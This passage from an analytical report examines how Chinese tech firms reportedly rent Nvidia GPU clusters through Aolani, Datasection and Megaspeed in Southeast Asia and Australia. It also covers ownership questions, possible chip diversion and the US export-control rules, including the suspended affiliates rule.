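Aolani's later announcements show only roughly how much of the cluster exists. Aolani (2026) announced in September that it would install 22,000 GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines early in 2027, for a total of more than 48,000. The other 26,000 or so must already be installed or due by then. Since $100 million buys only a few thousand such chips, most of the 26,000 are additions to what Aolani was operating in March. But that is still about 10,000 fewer than the number planned for ByteDance. The 22,000 are Blackwell Ultra chips, a later version than the B200, so they are probably a separate order. ByteDance's cluster may have shrunk, or Aolani may be installing it in stages.

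Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, planned for late 2027, compared with about 80 megawatts committed in 2026. The additional capacity could power roughly 240,000 GPUs at the power use implied by Aolani's September figures. However, letters of intent are usually not binding, and Aolani described the future customers only as "global hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and AI companies, which could include ByteDance.

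### Why Nvidia did not object

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, as it had told the Journal about the Jakarta deal, that it vets its partners before they receive its products. It added that the export rules allow clouds outside restricted countries "by design", and that winning their business would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. Nvidia argued that America had already lost the Chinese market to foreign competitors because of export controls, and should not repeat the mistake "across all of Asia".

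Nvidia was right about the law in March 2026. Exports of such chips to Malaysia did not typically need an American licence, and ByteDance was on neither the Entity List nor the American list of military end users. According to The Decoder, Malaysia introduced its own licensing requirement for advanced American chips in 2025, after cases of smuggling.

Nvidia described vetting Aolani as a partner but did not say whether it had examined ByteDance's plans. Its financial interest in Aolani has since grown through their September agreement, which includes revenue sharing and credit support. Tom's Hardware claimed in a subheading that BIS was "on board" too, but the article quotes nobody from BIS.

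### Tencent's contracts in Datasection's filings

Tencent's provider, Datasection, is easier to study because it is listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It sold data analysis and marketing services before it moved into AI infrastructure. The Financial Times reported that Datasection held rental contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from Tencent, according to Wccftech. In its filings, Datasection describes the customer as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers" and withholds the name at the customer's request. When Barron's asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable. The identification of Tencent therefore rests on anonymous sources.

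The filings match the reported numbers. The table combines two Datasection filings, *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025), from July, and *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), which revised an October contract in December.

| Term | July contract | October contract | October contract after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned site | Osaka | Sydney | Sydney |
| Chips | 5,000 B200s | 10,000 B200s | 10,000 B300s |
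| Annual fee | $135 million | $266 million | $297 million |
| One-off setup fee | None announced | None announced | $74 million |
| Initial term | Three years | Three years | Three years |
| Extension | Two years, at Datasection's discretion | Two years, at Datasection's discretion | Two years, at Datasection's discretion |
| Fees over three years | $406 million | $800 million | $891 million, plus the setup fee |

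The July contract and the original October contract total $1.206 billion for 15,000 chips. The single December deal that Tan describes therefore seems to be these two contracts, which the press linked to Tencent in December.

The customer clearly influenced both projects. Datasection (2025) announced on 4 July that it was developing the Osaka cluster "in response to a request from a potential client", and reported the signed contract six days later. For Sydney, the customer signed in October, and Datasection ordered the servers from the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec in December, according to Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*. The setup fee pays for a cluster configuration "dedicated exclusively to the Customer" and the design of its network and security.

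### One customer, two intermediaries

Datasection's AI business raised the company's sales to ¥33.6 billion in the year to March 2026, from ¥2.9 billion the year before, according to its *Annual Securities Report* (2026). Of these sales, 90.7% came from NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company through which the undisclosed customer rents its capacity. Datasection forecasts sales of ¥162 billion for the following year, about 80% of them from its three contracts with that customer.

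NowNaw was established in October 2022 and has share capital of ¥10 million, or about $64,000. Its representative director, Reika Omi, owns 90% of the company. Datasection reports no shareholding or personnel links between the two companies. NowNaw passes on payments, and Datasection also commissioned it to develop TAIZA, the software that manages the clusters, and to do part of the operation and maintenance work. NowNaw may therefore know more about how the customer uses the machines than Datasection, whose parent company had 26 employees.

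It is less clear who owns the chips. Benzinga wrote that Datasection owned the B200s, in a data centre near Osaka. But in March 2026 Datasection had only about ¥0.5 billion of equipment in use, plus ¥4.5 billion of data centre equipment not yet running. At the price Indosat paid, 5,000 Blackwell chips would have cost more than ¥30 billion. Datasection also spent ¥25.2 billion that year on "server usage fees". It probably rented the working servers from another company that owns them and resold the capacity to NowNaw. If so, it kept about 17% of what NowNaw paid, before staff and other costs.

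The service already running also appears to fall under a third contract, which is not in the table. Datasection's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) forecasts that the first Japanese site and Sydney will open in stages from July 2026, and that the existing service will bring in ¥79.9 billion over the year. At the July contract's price of about $27,000 per chip per year, that revenue would pay for roughly 19,000 chips. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports a similar number, 20,180 GPUs in operation in May. If the estimate is right, the three contracts cover about 34,000 chips, more than twice the number in the press reports and nearly as many as ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia.

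Some of those chips may not be in Japan. Datasection lists its AI revenue under "Asia" rather than "Japan", even though NowNaw is in Tokyo. The label could reflect where the machines are or where the customer behind NowNaw is.

### Applying the working test

The table compares the two clusters on the four facts that help identify a ghost cluster.

| Fact | ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia | Datasection's Sydney cluster |
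|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity | Reportedly all 500 racks, but no contract figure is public | All of the initial cluster |
| Length of contract | Unknown | Three years, or five if Datasection extends |
| Design and timing | ByteDance probably started the project; the racks are a standard product | The customer signed before Datasection ordered the servers, and paid for a dedicated configuration |
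| Loss if the customer leaves | Unknown, as is the source of the money | Unclear; the notices give annual fees but no cancellation terms |

The planned Sydney site is clearly a ghost cluster, whether or not the customer is Tencent. It is less certain that the plan will be carried out, because Datasection had paid nothing towards the planned ¥97 billion investment by the end of March 2026, and late deliveries had already delayed the site. In May, the company was still seeking $500 million to $1 billion to finance its clusters, according to w.media.

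The Malaysian cluster probably qualifies too, but the case for it rests on press reports of a plan.

### What long reservations do to the owner's independence

The five-to-seven-year reservations that Tan describes limit an owner's choice of customers. Suppose a GPU can earn a reasonable rent for six years. An owner that signs a two-year contract can choose its customers for the other four. A five-year contract leaves the owner only the last year, when the chip is worth least, and a seven-year contract would outlast the chip's useful life.

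If one customer has reserved the whole cluster, the owner has no income from other tenants to rely on, and a lender that relied on the contract will probably want a say before the owner ends it. The owner also needs another large contract to finance its next cluster, and it can get one most easily from the existing customer.

A regulator may be less able to rely on an owner to police its customer when that customer provides most of the owner's income. Aolani may have a contractual right to cut ByteDance off if it suspects a prohibited use, but using that right could bankrupt Aolani if ByteDance provides most of its income. Datasection would have lost nine-tenths of its sales last year if it had turned away its main customer.

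Datasection's terms favour the owner more than a seven-year reservation would. Three years of fees for Sydney, including the setup fee, come to $965 million, while the planned investment is about $620 million. Datasection could recover the cost of the equipment within the initial term, although it must also pay for power, space and interest. After that, it can hold the customer to the old price for two more years if rents have fallen, or look for a better offer if they have risen. A company that only did what its customer wanted would probably not get that option.

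However, the option's value depends on who owes the fees. Datasection describes its agreement with the customer as indirect, through NowNaw. NowNaw has $64,000 of share capital, and the fees are $297 million a year. If only NowNaw owes them, Datasection would depend on the customer's continued goodwill, whatever the contract says about extensions.

Datasection's funding gives another outside company influence over it. In October 2025, First Plus, a Singapore investor, received rights to buy 44 million new Datasection shares, more than the 29.8 million that existed in March 2026. First Plus can also nominate two directors, though it had not done so by that March, and it needs Datasection's approval to hold more than 33%. Datasection planned to spend the money from these shares on its data centres, along with loans and advance payments from customers.

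### Anchor tenants and dependent owners

On the most favourable reading, both deals involve ordinary cloud companies with an anchor tenant, a large customer whose commitment persuades lenders to finance a project. ByteDance has a large business outside China, including TikTok and more than a dozen AI apps, so it would have reason to want computing power there under any export rules. It also had plans beyond Malaysia. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) cites a report that the company intended to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell them in China.

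Aolani has at least one other customer. In September Aolani (2026) announced that it would supply FriendliAI, a San Francisco company that runs AI models for other businesses, but it did not say how many chips it would provide.

It is not unusual in this industry for a new company to have one huge order. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026) describes a Chinese materials supplier that set up a computing business in April 2026. By July it had signed three contracts in two months, each worth more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion). Under the latest, it will buy and install servers to the client's specifications. A Chinese supplier does not give its client the benefit of a foreign owner, so there are commercial reasons for such arrangements.

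Critics can answer that an anchor tenant normally joins a business that could find other tenants, while these owners would have little AI business without their current tenant. Aolani began in late 2023 and was still small when the ByteDance plan emerged. Datasection has existed since 2000, but it reported no AI infrastructure revenue before service for its undisclosed customer began in September 2025. On this reading, the provider mainly contributed what the tenant needed, a company that could lawfully own the chips. Aolani's Cayman Islands holding structure is weak evidence for this view, since many companies use one to raise money from foreign investors.

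The critical reading fits Datasection's revenue, and the favourable one fits the extension option in its contracts. There is too little evidence to choose between the two readings for Aolani. The full contracts would help more than further details about either company's history, because they would show whether the owner can act against its customer's wishes.

| Contract term | Consistent with an ordinary anchor tenant | Suggests that the owner depends on the tenant |
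|---|---|---|
| Advance payments | A deposit that counts towards the rent | Money to buy the chips, with a claim on them if the owner defaults |
| Idle capacity | The owner may rent it to others | The customer may refuse other tenants |
| New clusters | The owner may offer them to anyone | The customer has first claim on all of them |
| Failure by the owner | The customer may leave and recover its deposit | The customer may take over operations or appoint a new operator |
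| End of the contract | The owner keeps the chips and finds a new tenant | The customer may buy the chips for a token price |
| Change in the law | The owner may stop the service without penalty | The owner must pay compensation or provide equivalent capacity elsewhere |

A right to buy the chips for a token price would be the strongest evidence of dependence, because the "rent" would then be payment for the chips in instalments. It would also create a legal problem for ByteDance, which, like INF, would generally have needed an American licence to own the chips.

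The contract term on changes in the law has mattered more since BIS introduced its licence requirement for such data centres in November 2026. If the term lets the owner stop the service without penalty, the owner can comply and look for new tenants. If the owner must compensate the customer, complying could cost it more than the cluster is worth.

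## Megaspeed and the question of who controls the owner

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Like Aolani and Datasection, it was a small owner with a very large customer. But investigators also doubt that its registered owner controls it. American officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 to find out who owns it and where its chips went.

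### From a games company to a chip buyer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company called 7Road. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 7Road as a large gaming company. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* adds that it had a cloud business and financial backing from the Chinese government. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the American senator Tom Cotton (2025) called 7Road "Chinese government-owned". Even if he was right, 7Road sold the Singapore company in March 2023, five months after the first American controls on AI chips.

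The buyer was Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang. She became managing director of the acquired company, which was renamed Megaspeed. In November 2023 she sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's filings, names the present owner as Swiftdata, which was set up only in October 2023.

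| Period | Registered owner | Who reportedly ran the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to March 2023 | 7Road | Not reported |
| March to November 2023 | Huang Le Ltd | Alice Huang, as managing director |
| November 2023 to August 2025 | Swiftdata | Tan, as a director; Alice Huang, as chief executive in June 2025 |
| Since August 2025 | Swiftdata | Tan |

The third row is the odd one. According to a joint statement by the American Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed "CEO Alice Huang". That was 19 months after she sold the company and, according to press reports, stepped down as managing director. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Founders often sell a company and stay on to manage it, so this doesn't prove that the sale was a sham. But anyone who relied on the change of owner and director would have missed the person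 American agents regarded as head of the company.

Megaspeed worked through subsidiaries. The most important, Speedmatrix in Malaysia, bought most of the hardware, and others operated in Indonesia and Thailand. The subsidiaries rented space from data centre companies, as most cloud companies do. In Malaysia, Bridge Data Centres had set aside roughly 65 megawatts of capacity for Megaspeed, and DayOne rented 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix.

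### How much Megaspeed bought

Published totals for Megaspeed's business range from about $2 billion to $13.3 billion, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts | Period | Origin of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $2 billion | Nvidia hardware, including H100 and H800 chips | Published in October 2025 | New York Times investigation |
| $3 billion | All assets of the Singapore company | 2024 | Company accounts |
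| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware imported into Malaysia and Indonesia | 2023 to November 2025 | Customs data, in Bloomberg's investigation |
| $13.3 billion | Purchases, customer deposits, leases, loans and amendments | 2024 and 2025 | Internal records that Reuters reviewed |

The two hardware totals are compatible. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 units, which works out to $34,000 each, a plausible price for one chip and its share of a server. More than half were Blackwell chips, which came after the H100 and H800. The rest, at about $30,000 each, would have cost just under $2 billion.

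*Covert Compute*, a report by C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, also gives $4.6 billion. It credits the total to Bloomberg and the New York Times, so this is not a separate estimate.

The $13.3 billion comes from 110 contract approvals, which Reuters described in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The $13.3 billion is much too high as an estimate of imports. If Megaspeed bought a rack and then rented it out, the total could include the purchase, the customer's deposit and the rental contract. Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead.

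### Whose orders Megaspeed was filling

The same records are the best evidence of who the clusters were for. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, is the customer that appears most often. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries Reuters' list of the largest entries, including an agreement with Apex, listed at $1.1 billion, for an extra 44,820 petaflops of computing power by the end of February 2026. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.

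In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an order with Aivres, the server builder in the Jakarta deal, for 249 modules containing Nvidia's GB300 chips. The modules cost $3.2 million each, so they were probably full racks of 72 chips, or 17,928 chips in total. At 2.5 petaflops each, the same 16-bit speed as the chips in Jakarta, the chips would together provide 44,820 petaflops.

Two other entries also match. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and Apex signed an agreement for 2,248 "computing modules". Megaspeed was apparently buying exactly as many servers as Alibaba ordered.

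Alibaba seems to have paid for much of the hardware too. The records list refundable deposits from Apex in March 2025 of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per unit, close to the price of a rack. The two entries may overlap, since both amend the same agreement, which runs to March 2028. A tenant that deposits the full price of the machines is financing them, and Megaspeed would owe Alibaba the money if the deal collapsed.

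If the orders went through, these were ghost clusters under the working test, with Alibaba as the strategic user, regardless of who owns Megaspeed. That classification doesn't make the arrangement unlawful under the rules of the time.

### Three explanations and their legal consequences

There are three main explanations of what Megaspeed was, and some of them can be true together. An independent company could smuggle chips, and one under Chinese control could keep every chip in Malaysia.

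| Explanation | Who makes the decisions | Where the chips are | Legal position in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cloud company | Tan, or managers who answer to him | Data centres in Southeast Asia | Generally lawful |
| Company controlled from China | A person or company in China | Data centres in Southeast Asia | Purchases needed licences if the ultimate parent was a company with headquarters in China |
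| Channel for diversion | Anyone | Partly in China | Illegal without a licence, whoever owns Megaspeed |

### An independent cloud company

Megaspeed looks like a normal cloud company in several ways. Its website advertises two data centres, GB200 and H100 systems, storage and virtual servers. It had paying customers and reported revenue of $294 million in 2024, after none in 2023. In May 2025 it recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of data centre space from the Malaysian company YTL, with a bank guarantee of $300 million. Megaspeed would have little use for that much electricity if it meant to ship its chips to China.

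Bloomberg asked where Megaspeed got its money, since it had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and then imported hardware worth about 800 times that. Alibaba's deposits explain much of the funding, and the explanation is innocent, because customers' money pays for many clusters in this industry. But Megaspeed already had $3 billion in assets in 2024, before the deposits of March 2025, so earlier advances, loans or supplier credit must have paid for the first purchases.

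Megaspeed's accounts also show only $844,555 of cash spent on investments in 2024, although a cloud company that buys servers to rent out would normally record them as investments. Speedmatrix may have bought the machines on its own books, or Megaspeed may have bought them on credit. A trader that bought servers to resell would also report little investment, because it would record them as stock.

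The company's premises also looked too small for its business. The New York Times found a nearly empty office in Singapore and a small Malaysian storefront without engineers, according to Tom's Hardware. The landlords' staff may have looked after the machines, and a cloud company with one main customer needs few salespeople. Datasection also has few staff, but NowNaw does part of its operating work. Nobody has reported who did that work for Megaspeed.

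### A company controlled from China

Much of the evidence for Chinese control concerns Megaspeed's executives. According to Cotton's summary of the New York Times report, the few employees at the offices said they rarely saw the executives, most of whom were based in China. Cotton named the chief executive as James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, who is presumably Tan Yong Pong. Tom's Hardware also mentions ownership structures linked to shell companies in Shanghai.

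C4ADS searched corporate records for the owners and reported a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. The caution is justified. Such records can connect a shareholder to a Chinese address, business partner or former employer, but these ties are common among Singaporean businesspeople and don't show that anyone in China gives the orders.

The timing suggests that the sale to Swiftdata may have been a response to new US export rules. In October 2023 BIS announced that advanced chips would need a licence almost anywhere in the world if the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Swiftdata was created that month and owned Megaspeed by the end of November. A Chinese owner might have sold the company to comply with the rule or pretended to sell it to evade the rule, and the filings would look the same either way.

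Press reports have also alleged that Alice Huang has links to the Chinese government. Reuters could not verify the links, and China called the allegations a smear. Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated alleged links between her and Chinese intelligence, contrary to a Wall Street Journal article. At present, these allegations add little to the evidence about who controls Megaspeed.

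Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was entirely owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. The claim about shareholders fits the filings, since Swiftdata is a Singapore company and Tan is Singaporean. But Nvidia didn't publish its evidence, and a check of shareholders would not detect a nominee who holds shares for someone else. The claim that Megaspeed was operated outside China is harder to reconcile with reports that its executives lived in China.

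Alibaba's influence over Megaspeed is better documented than that of any hidden owner. Alibaba could probably have put heavy pressure on Megaspeed by asking for its deposits back or declining to renew its contract, but this contractual influence doesn't make Alibaba the ultimate parent.

### A channel for diversion

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres appeared able to hold. This gap led to suspicions of smuggling, but Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

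A rough calculation suggests a gap, though an uncertain one. At about two kilowatts per chip, the rate Aolani's figures imply, 136,000 chips would need around 280 megawatts, or somewhat less because the older models use less power. The space from Bridge and DayOne came to about 85 megawatts, enough for some 40,000 chips. YTL's 96 megawatts would bring the total to about 180. Megaspeed also had a lease in Malaysia with another company, Brightray Science, and projects in Indonesia and Thailand, which could have supplied the rest if they were large enough.

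The date the space became available also matters. American inspectors reportedly visited a Malaysian site in late 2024 and found Nvidia servers still in shipping crates. Tom's Hardware took this as a sign of plans to send them elsewhere, presumably to China. The servers may instead have arrived before the power and cooling were ready, which would also explain why imports exceeded visible capacity. Inspectors could distinguish between these explanations by returning later and checking serial numbers to see whether the same servers were running.

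The choice of chips is a further clue. Megaspeed's Singapore company signed for 166 H800 units for $42 million. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia had designed the H800 as a slower chip for China. A buyer in Singapore could have bought the faster H100. But the United States banned sales of the H800 to China in late 2023, so suppliers may have been clearing their stock. Either way, the order is very small compared with the others.

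Nvidia said it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and found all the chips on site. If the count was complete, it is the best evidence that no chips had been diverted by the date of the last visit. That is hard to judge, because Nvidia did not give the number of chips or their serial numbers, and Megaspeed had bought many of its servers from Aivres. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the result.

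Even a complete count of chips can go out of date if the chips are moved afterwards. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. Those would be fake sites, not ghost clusters in the sense used in this report.

Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the Commerce and Justice departments, six months before it publicly vouched for the company. The listing complicates Nvidia's reassurance, though a supplier may stop selling as a precaution without proof of wrongdoing. The July 2025 order for 249 racks from Aivres came a month after the listing. If Aivres delivered them, Nvidia's ban did not stop its chips from reaching Megaspeed through another seller. But Cotton and Tom's Hardware both reported that Megaspeed stopped buying in the summer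 of 2025, so the order may not have been fulfilled.

C4ADS has direct evidence of diversion, but not by Megaspeed. Using trade data from Southeast Asia, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which is equivalent to 0.3% of Megaspeed's reported imports. C4ADS also found, in Chinese government records, that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It says these totals almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. Its summary treats Megaspeed separately, as a case of opaque ownership.

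The internal records do not show hardware reaching China either, although contract approvals would be unlikely to show that. The case for diversion rests on boxed servers and an uncertain gap in capacity, while the evidence that Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba is detailed. Alibaba's demand could explain most of the purchases without any smuggling, but some of the chips could still have been diverted.

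Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that matched serial numbers to Aivres's and Nvidia's sales records would be much more informative than the inspections described so far, especially if the law firm let BIS check the results.

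### What governments and landlords did

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean police the following month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry as a result. The case had already been open for at least nine months when Cotton asked Commerce in October 2025 to investigate Megaspeed's ownership, but the public did not know its history until the two departments published their statement on 16 November 2026.

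They did so because of sudden publicity. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month over reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, and the company reinstated him 11 days later. Commerce issued its rule on remote access in the same week as the statement.

On 23 November BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. They now need a licence for any item covered by American export rules, and BIS will refuse by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not say that diversion had occurred, and no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported by then. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would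 pursue all legal avenues.

BIS can list a company on the basis of risk alone, so it could have acted much earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pressed for action on Megaspeed for months and that Commerce had stood in the way, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). In Commerce's defense, the Justice Department had requested a pause. Secrecy is a less convincing reason for the delay, because agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the case.

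The listing covers only seven named companies, and BIS has suspended its rule on affiliates until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). So if Tan or anyone else set up an eighth company, the listing would not automatically apply to it.

Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of Singaporean law. The government doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. A case there would probably depend on whether someone lied to a supplier about the buyer or the destination, not on whether Megaspeed needed an American licence. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigation was continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use the country "as a conduit" around American controls.

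In 2025, Malaysia, where most of the known data centre space is, said only that it was monitoring compliance. The day after the American listing, it advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports.

Bridge Data Centres, one of Megaspeed's landlords, acted months before the governments did. In February 2026 it told its lenders that Megaspeed would no longer occupy its Malaysian campus, and it gave the space to Zenplayer, an American cloud company. Speedmatrix was still a tenant of DayOne, so Tom's Hardware was premature in concluding that Megaspeed had essentially ceased to exist. In December DayOne told its banks that it would end the relationship within 90 days, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs*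 (2026). The newspaper's sources said that DayOne needed to do this to persuade investors to reconsider its prospects.

These exits put commercial pressure on Megaspeed, but they also create a problem for investigators. DayOne's 18 megawatts, also reported in Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026), could power more than 8,000 modern chips. If Speedmatrix has chips there, someone will have to move them or take them over, and a chip is easier to divert in transit than when it is running in a rack. An inspector would want the chips' serial numbers before the 90 days are up.

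### What shareholder records could settle

Swiftdata's records could show whether Tan owns all of its shares and when he acquired them. The records of Huang Le Ltd, in the British Virgin Islands, could show whether Alice Huang was its only owner or held shares for someone else, such as 7Road. If a Chinese company turned out to have been Megaspeed's ultimate parent throughout, many of the purchases would have needed licences, even if every chip is still in Malaysia. Nvidia's statement about Chinese shareholders would also be wrong.

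The contract for the November 2023 sale would be at least as useful, but neither the price nor the terms are public. A low price, a loan from the seller or a right to buy the company back would suggest that Alice Huang kept control after selling the shares. If Tan paid a realistic price with his own money, her later role as chief executive would look more like ordinary employment.

Even complete records would leave some doubt about control, because they would not show whether Tan had privately promised to follow someone's instructions. Investigators would need emails, bank records or witnesses to find such a promise. If Tan were acting for an individual in China rather than a company, it would also be less clear whether Megaspeed had an "ultimate parent" with headquarters there, although any false statements to suppliers could still be an offence.

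Shareholder records cannot show where the chips are or who used them. Investigators would need serial numbers to rule out diversion, and contracts and usage records to confirm that Alibaba was the user. Even if Tan proved to be a genuine owner who made his own decisions, Speedmatrix's order for 249 racks would still exactly match the petaflops in Alibaba's contract, and investigators would still have to establish whether the racks arrived.

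## Ownership thresholds and company registers

When BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026, it had to name each one because it had suspended, in a trade deal with China, the rule that would have extended the listing to their subsidiaries. To find out who is behind a company, governments mostly count the shares that restricted parties hold, check where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, or keep a register of the people who own each company. All three methods start from ownership, so they are better at identifying a hidden parent than a large customer.

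### The affiliates rule

Until 29 September 2025, an Entity List entry applied only to the listed company and to parts of it that were not legally separate, such as a branch in the same country. A listed company could set up a foreign subsidiary, which could buy goods without the licence its parent needed, until BIS found and listed the subsidiary too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed parties held at least 50%. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions office, so many exporters already had a way to check for it.

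The rule added together the holdings of all listed parties. In one of BIS's examples, Companies A and B, both on the Entity List, own 35% and 15% of Company C. Together they hold 50%, so C is restricted. C is also subject to the stricter of its owners' licensing terms. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for A and considers those for B case by case, so it would presume refusal for C, even if A held the 15% and B the 35%. The rule also combined holdings across different lists. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) gives the example of a company that is 30% owned by an Entity List company and 20% by one on the list of military end users.

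For indirect holdings, BIS looked at each link in the chain separately. If A owns 50% of B and B owns 50% of C, then B and C are both restricted, even though A's economic interest in C, or its share of C's profits, is only 25%.

The same method can miss a much larger interest. Suppose A owns 49% of B and 40% of C, and B owns the other 60% of C. A's economic interest in C is 40% plus 49% of B's 60%, or about 69%. But A's stake in B is just under the threshold, so B's shares in C do not count, and C is unrestricted. Davis Polk took this example from the Treasury's practice and expected BIS to follow that practice, though BIS had not explicitly said it would.

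The rule applied to a company's subsidiaries but not to its owners or their other companies. It would cover a new subsidiary of Megaspeed, but not a company that Tan Yong Pong, the reported owner of Megaspeed's parent, set up in his own name.

### What exporters had to find out

Exporters were strictly liable, so a company that shipped restricted goods to a covered affiliate without a licence broke the rule even if it did not know who owned its customer. An exporter that knew, or had reason to know, that a listed party owned part of the customer had "an affirmative duty to determine the percentage" (rule quoted in MassPoint, 2025). If it could not do so, it had to apply for a licence or find an exception. The application had to name the listed owner, describe the exporter's search and explain why the search had failed. If BIS then found that listed parties owned less than half of the customer,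 it would return the application as unnecessary.

An unclear stake therefore stopped the sale only if the exporter had some sign that a listed party was involved. A nominee who completely concealed the listed party might give no such sign. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* criticized BIS for not explaining how much checking it expected in that situation. Davis Polk thought BIS expected exporters to obtain ownership information in nearly every case.

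A holding just below 50% did not trigger the restrictions, even if the listed party controlled the company in practice. BIS treated a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that required the exporter to investigate further. A stake like the one-third that Inspur reportedly holds in Aivres's parent would be a red flag in a foreign company. The separate ban on knowingly supplying a front for a listed party has no ownership threshold and did not depend on the affiliates rule.

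The threshold was easy to check, but an owner with exactly half of a company could avoid it by selling 1% to a friend. BIS asked for comments on whether to lower it. A lower threshold would cover more companies actually under Chinese control, but also many in which a listed party was only a passive investor.

### Why BIS suspended the rule

The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The White House announced the suspension that month in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. According to Kharon, a company that sells ownership screening, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the suspension was "in return for" China suspending its licensing regime for rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need.

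BIS did not mention the deal in its Federal Register notice. It said it would continue to evaluate American security interests during the suspension, and estimated that exporters would file 245 fewer licence applications that year. That is a small number for a rule with such a wide reach, but it excludes exporters who would have dropped a customer rather than applied for a licence. Baker McKenzie pointed out that the suspension covered affiliates of every listed party, not just Chinese ones.

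The notice also set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. But in September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and extended the wider trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS postponed the rule's return to 10 January as well, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November. China announced matching two-month extensions the same day, including one for its suspended export controls on 16 American entities, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

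In early December 2026 the rule was still suspended. Whether it returns depends more on the trade talks than on any new finding about diversion. The suspension has given listed companies more than a year to reduce their holdings to 49%.

### The ultimate-parent test

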